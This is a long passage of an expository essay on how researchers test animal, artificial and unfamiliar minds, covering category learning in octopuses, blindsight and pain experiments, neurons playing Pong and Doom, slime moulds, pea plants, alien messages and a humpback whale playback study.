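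Training would take a long time. Bublitz and colleagues report that octopuses needed 60 to 459 trials to learn a single choice between two shapes, and each of the six types involves eight objects. Types I, II and IV would be a sensible start. Testing type I would show whether the octopuses can use each feature, and the similarity learner and the rule learner differ most clearly in their relative performance on types II and IV.

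### When different machinery gives the same order

Even if octopuses found type II easier than type IV, as people do, they might not be using rules. Nosofsky and colleagues fitted four computer models to their students' results. The best was ALCOVE, which stores every object it has seen and learns which features to attend to. It has no rules, but it reproduced the order of difficulty that seems to show people using them. Nosofsky and Johansen note that models of this kind also explain several other results that seemed to show people forming rules.

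Other designs also come close to the human pattern. *Cobweb* (2024) describes a program that sorts objects into a hierarchy of clusters and matches human learning on most of the six types. *Distilling Symbolic Priors* trained a neural network on problems generated from rules, and the network's order of difficulty matched that of Rational Rules. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) used an older language model, Claude 2, to write realistic category problems and trained a small network on them. The network's difficulties with the six types were similar to people's, although it learned much faster. Claude 2's own order of difficulty did not match people's.

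Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. An order of difficulty can rule out a mechanism, as it rules out the idea that people sort shapes by similarity alone, but it can't show which of the remaining mechanisms is at work.

One mechanism can also produce different orders of difficulty. When Nosofsky and Palmeri fitted the ALCOVE model to the results from the students who sorted colours, it fit best when it didn't learn what to attend to. With attention learning set to zero, it explained 94% of the variation in errors and put the six types in the right order. So if pigeons and people find different problems hard, they may have the same kind of learning system with one setting changed.

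Looking at individual answers helps, but the conclusion still depends on which theories the researcher compares. In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2015) compared 27 models of how people might solve a two-feature problem. The strategy people seemed to use depended heavily on which models the researchers compared, what kind of data they collected and how they chose the best model. The same caution applies to the claim that most of the macaques judged the two-feature discs mainly by stripe width.

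### Animal tests for artificial agents

Artificial systems can show how much a shared pattern of difficulty reveals about how minds are built, because researchers know how they built the systems. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual laboratory for testing them. A computer program, or a child at a keyboard, controls an animal in a fenced arena and sees what the animal would see. The animal can move forwards and backwards and turn. Some coloured spheres count as food, and certain zones on the floor are harmful. The score drops slightly with each step, which gives the player a reason to hurry, much as hunger does for a laboratory animal. Experimenters can add walls, tunnels, ramps, movable blocks and buttons that release food.

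In one experiment, an agent had to collect ten pieces of food that fell from a tree. One program followed a few hand-written instructions, such as heading for food and turning when stuck. Another, Dreamer-v3, was a neural network with 200 million adjustable values that had learned from a million steps of practice. A third moved at random, for comparison. Over 100 trials, the scores of the hand-written program and Dreamer-v3 did not differ significantly, and both did far better than the random one. If the two had been animals, an observer could not have told from these scores that only one had learned to forage.

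The agents performed differently on another problem, in which they had to press a button that worked only from the front to get food. The hand-written program couldn't tell which side was the front and did no better than the random one. Dreamer-v3 learned to press the button, and did so better when the experimenters started it close to the button and then gradually further away, as a trainer would when shaping an animal's behavior.

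The environment also includes 900 tasks modelled on animal experiments, in ten levels. In some, food rolls behind a wall and the agent has to remember where it went. In others, the agent has to choose the larger amount of food or use a block to reach food. Voudouris and colleagues compared several programs with 59 children aged 6 to 10, who had done some of the tasks in an earlier study. The children and every program had difficulty remembering hidden objects, comparing quantities and using objects to get food.

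This is weak evidence that some problems are hard for any learner. Dreamer-v3 trained on the levels in order while continuing to practice earlier ones, so it got roughly nine times as much practice on the first level as on the last. That might explain its pattern of difficulty, but not the children's, or that of two programs from an earlier competition, which had trained on other tasks. However, the children and the programs all steered with the same few movements, so clumsy controls could have made some levels harder for all of them. Comparing whole levels could also hide differences in which individual tasks were hard for each of them.

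Language models can share human difficulties because they learned from human writing. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds of difficult sentence by how well people and language models understood them. Larger models generally had rankings more like people's. The main exception was sentences that at first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation, which were relatively harder for the models. The models share no ancestor with us, but they learned from our writing, so this resemblance is much weaker evidence of a universal order of difficulty than the same result from an octopus would be.

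If an agent shows the same pattern of difficulty as an animal, the agent's design is enough to produce that pattern. This refutes the claim that the pattern requires something the agent lacks, such as language. The match doesn't show that the animal works the same way, as the two foraging programs show. A mismatch can be more informative because it counts against the agent's design as an explanation of the animal, provided both had comparable training and could see and do what the task required.

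Known designs can also help test an experiment before it starts. A researcher could write three programs, one that learns by similarity, one that learns rules and one that only memorises, then give each the training planned for the octopuses, with the same number of trials and the same rate of careless errors. If the programs' results don't differ enough to tell them apart, the experiment won't show how an octopus learns either, and the researcher can change it before spending six months on each animal.

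## Can such tests show what an animal is aware of or feels?

An octopus that gets a box through a tight hole has shown what it can do, but not whether doing so feels like anything to it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel drew this distinction in his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, arguing that an animal is conscious if there is something it is like to be that animal. A zoologist could learn everything about how a bat finds moths by their echoes and still not know what finding them that way is like for the bat.

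Researchers usually ask people what they are aware of or feel. They can't ask an animal, so some have looked for tasks that a conscious subject would perform differently from an unconscious one.

### Monkeys that find a light and report none

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for vision in the brain's outer layer, can leave a person blind on one side. When pressed to guess, some of these people can point to a light on that side while insisting that they see nothing there. This is called *blindsight*. So a monkey that touches a light hasn't necessarily shown that it is aware of the light.

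In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig reported experiments on monkeys with this kind of damage. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes their two tasks. In the first, a light flashed in one of the four corners of a touchscreen, and the monkey earned a reward by touching that corner. The monkeys got more than 90% right even on their blind side. In the second task, some trials had no light, and on those the monkey was supposed to touch a large white square. When a light appeared on their blind side, the monkeys touched the white square, as if there had been no light.

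A later experiment, *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight*, required monkeys to respond one way to a single light and another way to two lights. When one of two lights fell on the blind side, two of the three monkeys consistently responded as if they had seen only the other light.

In 2006 the philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected that the first two tasks differ in more than the white square. The second has more rules to remember, which may make a monkey concentrate harder and notice less at the edges. The monkey might have been aware of the lights in the first task and missed them in the second. Allen-Hermanson accepts that the experiments don't rule this out, but he finds it unlikely because damage to the visual cortex shouldn't cause a memory problem. He suggests having the monkey give both answers about the same flash, as human patients do.

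A monkey could also behave this way with only one kind of vision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a light on the good side produces a brain signal averaging 8 units, a light on the blind side 2.5, and an empty corner 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. A monkey that has to choose a corner, and chooses the one with the strongest signal, will find the blind-side light about 90% of the time. If it can also answer "no light", it needs a cut-off. A sensible one would be 4, halfway between the averages for a good-side light and an empty corner. With that cut-off, it will report about 93% of blind-side lights as absent.

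An experimenter could check this by dimming the lights on the good side until the monkey finds them no more often than those on the blind side. If it still reported the dim lights and denied the others, a weak signal alone would not explain the denials.

### Cues that push in opposite directions

In *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) looked for a task in which awareness would reverse the subject's behaviour. They showed 36 people two treasure chests on a screen and flashed a star at one of them. The reward was always in the other chest. People who could see the star soon learned to choose the chest without it. When the star lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds before another image masked it, people said they hadn't seen it, but they chose the chest with the star more than half the time.

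Rhesus monkeys did the same. They learned the rule when the cue was easy to see, but when it was barely visible they were right only 43.5% of the time, over hundreds of trials. Without any information from the cue, they would have been right half the time, so the cue must have drawn them towards the wrong side.

A longer cue may be easier to learn from simply because it is a stronger signal. Crump and Birch, in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, describe how researchers addressed this problem in people. Partway through the experiment, the researchers told some volunteers about the brief cues. Many then began to see them and did nearly as well as with the long ones, although the cues hadn't changed. Researchers can't tell a monkey about the cues. Crump and Birch find it reasonable to assume that macaques are like people in this respect, since their brains are so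 similar, but they wouldn't accept that assumption for bees or octopuses.

They propose a version that doesn't depend on the resemblance. The experimenter would vary the length of the cue and look for a sudden jump in performance, for example at 50 milliseconds. The experimenter would then look for a jump at the same length in other tasks that seem to need awareness in people, such as reversal learning or linking two events separated by a gap. If the jump came at about 50 milliseconds in all of them, it would be hard to attribute the jumps to signal strength, because there is no obvious reason for such different tasks to need the same strength.

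The neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund rejects the whole approach. In *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024), he argues that the monkey test is circular. The researchers know that it detects awareness only because people told them what they had seen, so using it on monkeys assumes that an animal that responds like a person also feels like one, which is what the test was supposed to show. He says that a cue may simply have to be strong enough to enter working memory before an animal can use it to override a reflex. He raises a similar objection to a 2020 experiment in which crows' brain activity matched their reports of faint lights. An animal that decides whether a light was there must have brain activity that matches its decision, whether or not it is aware of the light.

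### Declining to answer

*Towards a comparative science of emotion* notes that people are confident about what they consciously see, while people with blindsight feel they are guessing. Some researchers have therefore tried to find out whether animals know when they are unsure.

In an *opt-out test*, the animal can skip a question. For example, a monkey might judge whether a tone is high or low, earning six pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong one and four for skipping. Monkeys and dolphins have tended to skip the hard questions in tests like this, as people do.

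The simpler account is that the animal has learned what each tone is worth. If it gets a very high tone right 95% of the time, answering earns 5.7 pellets on average, more than skipping does. If it gets a middling tone right half the time, answering earns 3, so skipping is better. An animal could learn these averages without any sense of doubt.

In 2001 Robert Hampton tested whether two rhesus monkeys could judge their own memory. They saw a picture, waited, and then, before the test pictures appeared, chose between a memory test and a smaller but certain reward. On some trials they had to take the test, and they did worse on those than on the tests they had chosen. Nothing on the screen indicated whether they would remember, so they were probably responding to the state of their own memory and not just to a learned cue. But a simple program could also decline to answer when its stored record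 was weak, so the result doesn't show that the monkeys felt unsure.

### Two rooms and an injured arm

Researchers who want evidence of pain look at what an injury changes later, because an immediate reaction can start before any pain is felt. The Brooks Institute's *Cephalopod Cognition and Sentience* (2025), a review of research on octopuses and their relatives, explains that when a person pulls a hand off a hot stove, the spinal cord starts the movement before the person feels anything.

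In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook published an experiment of this kind on four groups of seven or eight Bock's pygmy octopuses. Her tank had a spotted room at one end and a striped room at the other. On the first day, each octopus explored for 15 minutes while a camera recorded which room it preferred. On the second day, Crook sedated it, injected one arm, let it recover, and shut it in one of the rooms for 20 minutes. She then repeated this with a second injection and the other room. Five to six hours later, she let the octopus explore freely again.

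| Before time in the preferred room | Before time in the other room | Later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Salt water | No clear change |
| Dilute acetic acid | Salt water | Avoided the room it had preferred |
| Dilute acetic acid | Local anaesthetic on the acid injury | Moved to the other room |
| Salt water | Local anaesthetic | No clear change |

The octopuses received their injections outside the rooms, so they were avoiding the place where they had spent 20 minutes with acid in an arm, not the place where they had been injected. During those 20 minutes, all the octopuses injected with acid groomed the injection site with their beaks, and they stripped away a small patch of skin. Recordings from dissected octopuses showed that acid in an arm caused signals to travel towards the brain for more than half an hour, and that the anaesthetic stopped these signals.

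The evidence that octopuses value relief is weaker than the evidence that they avoid harm. Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that Crook's experiment lacked a control group that received acid, then salt water instead of the anaesthetic, and then went into the other room. The second row of the table shows that acid alone makes an octopus avoid the room it had preferred. An octopus that avoids one end of the tank will spend more time in the rest of it, so the animals in the third row might have moved even if the anaesthetic had given them no relief.

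Testing with a local anaesthetic can't distinguish pain from a reflex, because the drug blocks the signal before it reaches the brain. *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* describes an early test in which glass prawns rubbed and groomed an antenna that experimenters had brushed with acid or caustic soda, and did so less if the antenna was numb. This would happen whether or not prawns can feel pain. Schnell and colleagues think an injured animal choosing to take a drug that acts in the brain would be stronger evidence.

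### A pattern halfway between good and bad

Anxious people tend to read ambiguous remarks as hostile. To look for something similar in animals, researchers use a *judgement bias* test. They teach an animal that one signal means food and another means no food, then present a signal halfway between them. An animal in a bad emotional state should be more likely to respond as if no food is coming.

In *Stress produces negative judgement bias in cuttlefish*, Giancola-Detmering and Crook (2024) tested 32 young cuttlefish in a small maze with two rooms. For some animals, vertical stripes on a room's back wall meant shrimp and horizontal stripes meant no food. For others, the patterns were reversed. To pass, a cuttlefish had to enter the correct room first in two of three trials, which would happen half the time by guessing, and search only that room in two of the three. It then had to show less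 interest when both rooms carried the no-food pattern. Seventeen animals passed.

Nine of the cuttlefish then spent six days in a bare tub, and twice a day for the last three days an experimenter chased them with a net and briefly trapped them. The other eight stayed in their usual tubs, which had plants and shells. In the test, one room had diagonal stripes and the other had the pattern that meant no food. The stressed cuttlefish took longer to enter the diagonal room, spent less time hunting there, and were less likely to choose it first.

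Giancola-Detmering and Crook admit that this is odd. A cuttlefish that had learned the patterns, and saw the diagonal as halfway between them, should have preferred it to a pattern that had never brought food. The stressed animals may have been afraid of a new pattern, or may not have learned the old ones well. Giancola-Detmering and Crook reply that the stressed cuttlefish also hunted less in the diagonal room and tended not to leave the start box at all. But being chased with a net for three days might make an animal reluctant to go anywhere. Testing them with the food pattern too would help. If stressed cuttlefish approached it as quickly as calm ones and slowed down only for the diagonal, general fear wouldn't explain the result.

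Even a clear result would not answer Nagel's question, since stress could lower an animal's expectations without making it feel anything. The Brooks Institute notes that cautious researchers write of an "emotion-like state", which functions like an emotion but may or may not involve conscious feeling.

### Paying to avoid harm

If an animal responds to a shock only by reflex, the same shock should always produce the same response. An animal that puts up with more harm for a better reward must be weighing the two against each other, and some researchers think pleasure and pain exist to make such comparisons possible.

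In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Some crabs left, but fewer left when the shell was a kind that hermit crabs prefer. The shock was the same, so the value of the shell must have affected whether they left.

Schnell and colleagues found no properly controlled test of whether octopuses or their relatives will accept more harm or risk for a better reward. The closest cases have other explanations. Octopuses attacked hermit crabs that carried stinging anemones and gave up after repeated stings, but nobody tested whether they would put up with more stings for better food. At one of the two sound frequencies tested, hungry cuttlefish needed a stronger signal of an approaching predator before they fled. They may have been risking more for a meal, or hunger may have dulled their senses.

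A better experiment would vary the harm and the reward separately, much as demand-curve experiments vary the work an animal must do for food. An octopus might have to reach through mildly irritating water for a poor meal or a good one. If it accepted more irritation for the better meal, that would show that it weighs irritation against food. A program can do the same, so the result would not by itself show that the octopus feels the irritation.

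### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that evidence of this kind, taken together, is enough to act on. He was part of the group led by Schnell that reviewed more than 120 studies for evidence of eight signs of sentience, the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

| Sign | Confidence that octopuses show it |
|---|---|
| Nerve endings that detect harm | High or very high |
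| Brain regions that combine information from several senses | High or very high |
| Pathways from those nerve endings to those regions | High or very high |
| Painkillers or anaesthetics change the response to harm | High |
| Weighing harm against reward | Medium |
| Protecting or tending the injured spot | Very high |
| Complex learning about harm | Very high |
| Valuing a painkiller when injured | Medium |

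Schnell and colleagues say no single sign proves sentience, but that several together can make it irresponsible to ignore the possibility. Scientists already reason this way about mice and rats, and the group sees no reason to do so only with mammals. An earlier version of the review, led by Birch, persuaded the British government to include octopuses, crabs and lobsters in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Brooks Institute review, edited by Birch, recommends assuming that even nautiluses can feel pain, although there is very little evidence about them either way.

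Gutfreund's objection applies to the whole list, because an animal could show all eight signs without feeling anything. He thinks no experiment could solve this problem, even in principle. But he accepts that it is sensible to assume animals feel as we do when deciding how to treat them. So he and Birch disagree more about what science can establish than about whether to be careful with octopuses.

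*Designing Brains for Pain* makes a more specific case against pain in octopuses. Octopuses still try to escape harm after surgeons remove one part of the brain, and they can still learn from shocks in visual tasks, which depend on a different part. The paper argues that if pain causes all these behaviours, several separate regions would each have to produce it, which seems unlikely. But pain might arise in a region that the surgery left intact, or some of the behaviours might not need pain.

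One reply to Gutfreund is that nobody could meet his standard. The pain researcher Terry Walters told Scientific American that he didn't think anyone could prove that another organism, even another human, feels conscious pain as we do. We still believe that other people feel pain, partly because they resemble us. That reasoning is harder to apply to octopuses because they resemble us so little.

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that octopuses feel pain, and that if they do, they would avoid the acid room nine times in ten. If octopuses that feel nothing would avoid it only three times in ten, seeing one avoid it should raise your estimate to about 56%. If they would also avoid it nine times in ten, your estimate should stay at 30%. Gutfreund in effect holds that animals without feelings would pass every such test just as often as animals with them. Birch has to show that they would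 pass at least some of the tests less often.

No octopus is known to feel nothing, so nobody can measure how often an octopus without feelings would pass these tests. The best available substitute is to find out what people can't do unconsciously, which is why Crump and Birch want to test many abilities at once. But an octopus might be able to do some of those things unconsciously.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) ask of each proposed sign of feeling whether an artificial system could have the same function without independent evidence that it feels anything. If so, they count the sign as evidence of information processing, which isn't sufficient to show feeling. They acknowledge that the function might still be necessary for consciousness in a living animal. Almost any precisely described behaviour could fail this test,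 so the test can't distinguish a good behavioural experiment from a bad one.

Their practical advice is more useful. They recommend reporting confidence that an animal is suffering separately from how serious the suffering would be. Someone could then have little confidence that octopuses feel pain and still object to injuring them. They also report that the overall strength of evidence was low or very low for 13 of 20 tools for assessing pain in farm animals, so the difficulty extends to animals with familiar brains.

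Getting stronger evidence about pain would usually require hurting more animals. To fill the gap in Crook's experiment, someone would have to inject more octopuses with acid. A day after their training, Crook killed the ones she had injected. Such experiments become harder to justify as it seems more likely that octopuses feel pain.

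## Could the method work on a mind about which nothing is known?

Before Robyn Crook tested octopuses for pain, she knew that they could tell spots from stripes, that acid would irritate them, and which animal in the tank was her subject. Someone studying a completely unfamiliar mind might know none of this.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo sort tests into five levels by how much the tester still has to find out about four things: how fast and detailed the signals should be, the channel (such as light or sound), the subject's rewards, and who or what the subject is.

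| Level | Timing and resolution | Channel | Rewards | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| 2 | Unknown | Known | Known | Known |
| 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Known | Known |
| 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A pigeon facing lit keys is at level 1, because psychologists have spent decades working out how to test pigeons. An octopus is roughly at level 2. Experimenters know that it sees, touches and tastes and that it eats crab, but they still set the pace of the tasks partly by trial and error. A slime mould, which is a single giant cell, is nearer level 3. It will grow towards oats, but this takes hours, and nobody knows all the signals it responds to. An extraterrestrial that landed in front of us would be at level 4, and one on an unidentified planet would be at level 5.

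At level 5, the tester may not know what counts as one subject. An ant colony can solve problems that no single ant can. The Game of Life is a computer grid whose squares switch on and off by simple rules. A pattern of five squares called a glider moves across the grid, and some researchers treat it as a minimal agent. Someone searching for minds would have to decide whether gliders are worth testing.

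### Searching without a reward

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's search procedure uses past scores to choose the next task and configuration. It can also cover an unknown channel if the tester varies the channel too. They advise beginning with very easy tasks, so that the subject is sometimes right by accident, gets a reward and starts to pay attention. One of their earlier tests begins at high speed and slows down if the subject does badly. Starting slowly would be riskier, since a tester could spend years waiting for one answer from a subject that would have preferred a faster pace.

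A tester choosing among 5 channels, 10 speeds and 10 levels of detail would have 500 combinations to try. At 20 trials each, the search would take 10,000 trials, or about a year and a half at an octopus's pace of 18 a day. A subject that only guessed would score 16 or more out of 20 on about three of the combinations, so the tester would have to repeat the promising ones. Testing 20 possible rewards as well would lengthen the search to about 30 years.

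The bigger problem with unknown rewards is that the scores no longer help the tester decide what to change. If a hungry animal eats the food but scores 50%, the tester has a reason to change the channel or the speed. If the tester doesn't know whether the subject wants the reward, a score of 50% could mean that any or all of the channel, the speed and the reward are wrong. Correcting one of them may not raise the score if another is still wrong, so the tester may not learn that the change was right.

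Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest learning the subject's goals first, by watching its habits and seeing which changes it resists, as zoologists do with animals and children do with bugs. Resisting change isn't enough to show a goal, because a marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom when pushed. William James described a better sign in 1890. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card in the way, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon finds another route. A tester could therefore block whatever the subject usually does and see if it reaches the same result in a new way.

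Even a good search can't show that there is no mind to find, since an untried configuration might always raise the best score.

### Neurons playing Pong

Experimenters can exchange signals with cultured neurons, which respond to electrical pulses and produce them. But it's unknown what would reward a layer of cells in a dish, which doesn't eat and has no obvious wants.

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered in electrodes. They connected the chip to a simple version of Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to intercept a ball, and called the system DishBrain. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the neurons. The ball's height determined which electrode pulsed, and its distance from the paddle determined how fast, from 4 to 40 times a second. Software moved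 the paddle up or down according to which of two other areas of the culture was more active.

Kagan and colleagues based the feedback on the *free energy principle*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings acts to make what it senses more predictable. If so, neurons should change their activity to avoid unpredictable signals. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, random electrodes pulsed at random times for four seconds, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

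If predictability is a reward for anything that maintains itself, it should work as a reward for an extraterrestrial too. That would solve the problem of not knowing what an unfamiliar mind finds rewarding.

Kagan and colleagues found that cultures of both kinds made longer runs of hits in the last 15 minutes of a 20-minute session than in the first 5, but the controls didn't. The controls were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but got no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. The human neurons started out worse than the controls and ended up better than all of them.

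The analysis behind this result treated 239 sessions as independent, though they came from only 20 cultures, which makes the statistics look more certain than they are. In a follow-up over three days, the cultures showed no significant improvement from one day to the next. An animal that had learned a game would normally start the second day better than it started the first, so the neurons may have been adjusting only temporarily.

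In the follow-up, cultures improved over a session when they got predictable signals after hits and random ones after misses, but not when the ball bounced back after a miss. A third group, for which all signals stopped for a while after a miss, did better than the cultures without feedback but didn't improve significantly during the session. This doesn't fit the theory well, because silence seems about as predictable as a signal can be. Kagan and colleagues found that the neurons' own activity became more disordered after silence than after random pulses, so perhaps silence was surprising to the neurons. But if experimenters can only tell what is surprising by measuring the response, they can't use the theory to choose a reward in advance.

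Besides being unpredictable, the random signal had twice the voltage of the predictable one and lasted 40 times as long, according to *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025). In *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, a 2022 article that Scientific American reprinted, the neuroscientist Takuya Isomura says it isn't yet clear whether the neurons were seeking predictability or responding to some other aspect of the signals. One test would be to match the signals in voltage and length, then swap them so that hits bring the random one. If the neurons then learned to miss, predictability would be a much better explanation.

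Many neuroscientists objected to the word "sentience" in the title. Thirty of them signed Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, which disputed the claim that the neurons had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used the word in a modest sense. Their original paper had defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In the reply, they proposed that future papers include glossaries.

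The critics have the stronger case. By that definition a slime mould is probably sentient, and most readers will take "sentient" to mean that the neurons felt something, which the experiment didn't test. Kagan himself says in *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* that the neurons show no signs of consciousness.

### When the interface can learn too

*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes cultured neurons that steered a simulated aircraft and a robot before DishBrain. Researchers have since tried harder games and other kinds of feedback.

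Khajehnejad and colleagues found that the cultures played Pong better than three standard learning programs that had practised for 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. This shows that the cells adjust quickly, but programs of this kind normally practise for far longer and then play far better than any culture has.

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) describes training organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, to balance a pole on a moving cart. They succeeded 4.5% of the time with randomly chosen training signals and 46% of the time when the training adapted to their performance. Adaptive training is a promising way round the problem of unknown rewards, since experimenters can look for signals that improve performance without a theory of what acts as a reward for the tissue.

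In February 2026 Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, posted a video of 200,000 human neurons playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. The neurons played clumsily, and their character died often. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the neurons worked with a learning program, and the two together did better than the program alone.

It's unclear how much the neurons contributed. A conventional computer program turned the game into electrical pulses, and another, the decoder, turned the neurons' activity into moves. Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the software, warned that the decoder tends to learn to play the game itself, with the neurons just passing signals along (Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). He included settings that replace the decoder's output with random values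 or zeros, so that others can check whether the neurons matter.

This is the Clever Hans problem again, with software in place of the questioner. A fair interface shouldn't add information about the task, but one that learns from the game's rewards can easily learn the whole solution itself. A search for an unknown mind's channel and timing would almost certainly use software that learns, so it would need a control in which the same software trains for just as long on something with no mind, such as a recording of the neurons' activity from another day.

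### Subjects without a brain

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and two colleagues spread pieces of a slime mould through a small maze, where the pieces joined into one organism that filled every corridor. When the experimenters put food at two points, the slime mould withdrew from the dead ends over several hours and left one thick tube between the food sources, usually along the shortest route.

The slime mould solves a real problem by finding a short route, but this doesn't show learning. Fluid streams back and forth through its tubes, and the tubes that carry more of it thicken while the rest shrink. That is enough to pick out a short route without the slime mould ever making a choice and finding out that it was wrong.

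Better evidence of learning came in 2016, when Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge coated with quinine or caffeine to reach food. Both are bitter but were harmless at that strength. The slime moulds hesitated at first, but after several days they crossed about as fast as others on a plain bridge. Those that had got used to one substance still hesitated at the other, so they hadn't just become less sensitive to everything. Getting used to something harmless is called *habituation*, and it is one of the simplest kinds of learning, much simpler than learning which of two options is rewarded.

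Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) claimed in *Learning by Association in Plants* that peas can learn to associate wind with light. They grew seedlings in a Y-shaped maze with a fan and a light on its arms. For three days the fan always blew before the light came on, from the same arm as the light for some plants and from the opposite arm for others. Then the fan blew without any light, and each plant had to grow into one arm or the other. They reported that trained plants used the wind to grow towards where the light should have been, while untrained plants ignored it. Using both arrangements was a good precaution, since a plant merely drawn to wind would have grown towards the fan in either one.

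Markel (2020) repeated the experiment with more plants in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* and didn't find the effect. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that Markel's procedure was unsuitable for testing this kind of learning. They may be right, but one could make the same objection to any failed replication, and the original claim would need a successful replication by somebody else to be convincing. *Debunking a myth* cites a review that found nobody had replicated any of the earlier positive results on such learning in plants.

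The peas also show how little data a slow subject may provide. A pigeon can make 80 choices in eight minutes, but a seedling takes days to make one and can't reverse it. If trained plants chose the correct arm 65% of the time, an experimenter would need about 85 of them to have an 80% chance of telling this from guessing.

*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* says that disputes about plant intelligence are mostly about what to call the facts. For example, everyone agrees that dodder, a parasitic plant, finds its hosts by smell, but they disagree about whether that is cognition. The dispute over the peas, though, is about whether the effect exists.

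### Messages with no reply

All these experimenters could act on their subjects and see what happened. With extraterrestrials, we might only be able to send or receive a message.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo discuss how to recognise a message in a signal from space. A signal with a very short description, such as a steady pulse, could easily come from a pulsar, a spinning star that emits regular flashes. A signal with no description shorter than itself looks like noise. A message meant for strangers should fall in between, with later parts that depend on earlier ones. This test would work only if the senders wanted strangers to understand, because efficiently compressed messages look like noise to anyone without the code.

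The best-known attempt to write a message for aliens is Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, which the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published in 1960. It begins with groups of pulses that stand for numbers. It then gives many true statements, such as "five pulses, a new signal, three pulses", from which the receiver is meant to work out that the new signal means "is greater than". Later parts introduce logic and units of time, then conversations between characters. In one, a character asks for the number that gives 5 when doubled, another answers 5/2, and the first replies with a signal for "good". Other answers get a signal for "bad".

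No one rewards or corrects the receiver, but the receiver can still get feedback from the message. A receiver who thinks they have understood the first hundred statements can predict what the next will look like and check. The receiver can also see which answers the characters in the conversations are rewarded for.

Suppose a receiver suspects that the new signal means either "is greater than" or "is different from". "Five, signal, three" is true on both readings. But if the signal meant "is different from", the larger number should come second about half the time, and the chance of it coming first in all of ten statements would be about one in a thousand. So true examples can rule out a wrong meaning without anyone saying "no", as long as the sender didn't choose them in a peculiar way.

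Some mistakes would remain however many such examples the sender included. If every pulse is equally long, five pulses also last longer than three, so the signal could mean "takes more time than". The sender could fix this by including five short pulses and three long ones, but only after thinking of the mistake. Freudenthal had to imagine every mistake in advance because he could not see them happen, as a teacher watching a pupil can.

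The delay in communicating across interstellar distances rules out ordinary training. The nearest star is a little over four light years away, so a question and its answer would take about eight and a half years. The Rostock octopuses needed at least 60 trials to learn a single discrimination, which would take 510 years at one trial per round trip. Rewards are an even worse problem, because food that arrives eight years after the correct choice won't reinforce it.

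Sending many problems at once would help, because the receivers could return all their answers together and one exchange might show which problems they find harder. But there would be no chance to adjust the interface, and adjusting it is the part of the method that has mattered most with animals. A cleverer plan is to send a program that could set problems and respond to answers at the other end without delay. The programmer Paul Fitzpatrick's CosmicOS, a project inspired by Lincos, is designed to teach receivers a simple programming language so that they can run the programs in the message, though they would have to understand a lot before they could start one.

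### Rehearsing with a whale

Some researchers treat studying animals as practice for meeting extraterrestrials, and Magnasco and Reiss's octopus project has "Non-Terrestrial Intelligences" in its title. *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange of calls with a humpback whale off Alaska.

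On 18 August 2021 researchers recorded a "whup", which humpbacks probably use to keep in contact, from a scattered group of nine whales. The next day they played it through an underwater speaker. A female called Twain, at least 38 years old, came within about 100 metres of the boat and stayed for 20 minutes. The speaker played the whup 38 times and Twain called 36 times. The hydrophones picked up no whups in the 20 minutes before or after.

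Observers on the upper deck, who didn't know what the speaker was playing or when, recorded Twain's behaviour. McCowan and colleagues used their notes to divide the exchange into three phases, which they called engagement, agitation and disengagement. During agitation, Twain made the wheezy, forceful blows that humpbacks make when excited or upset, and during disengagement she swam away. The gap before her call was much more likely to match the gap before the recorded call during engagement than during agitation.

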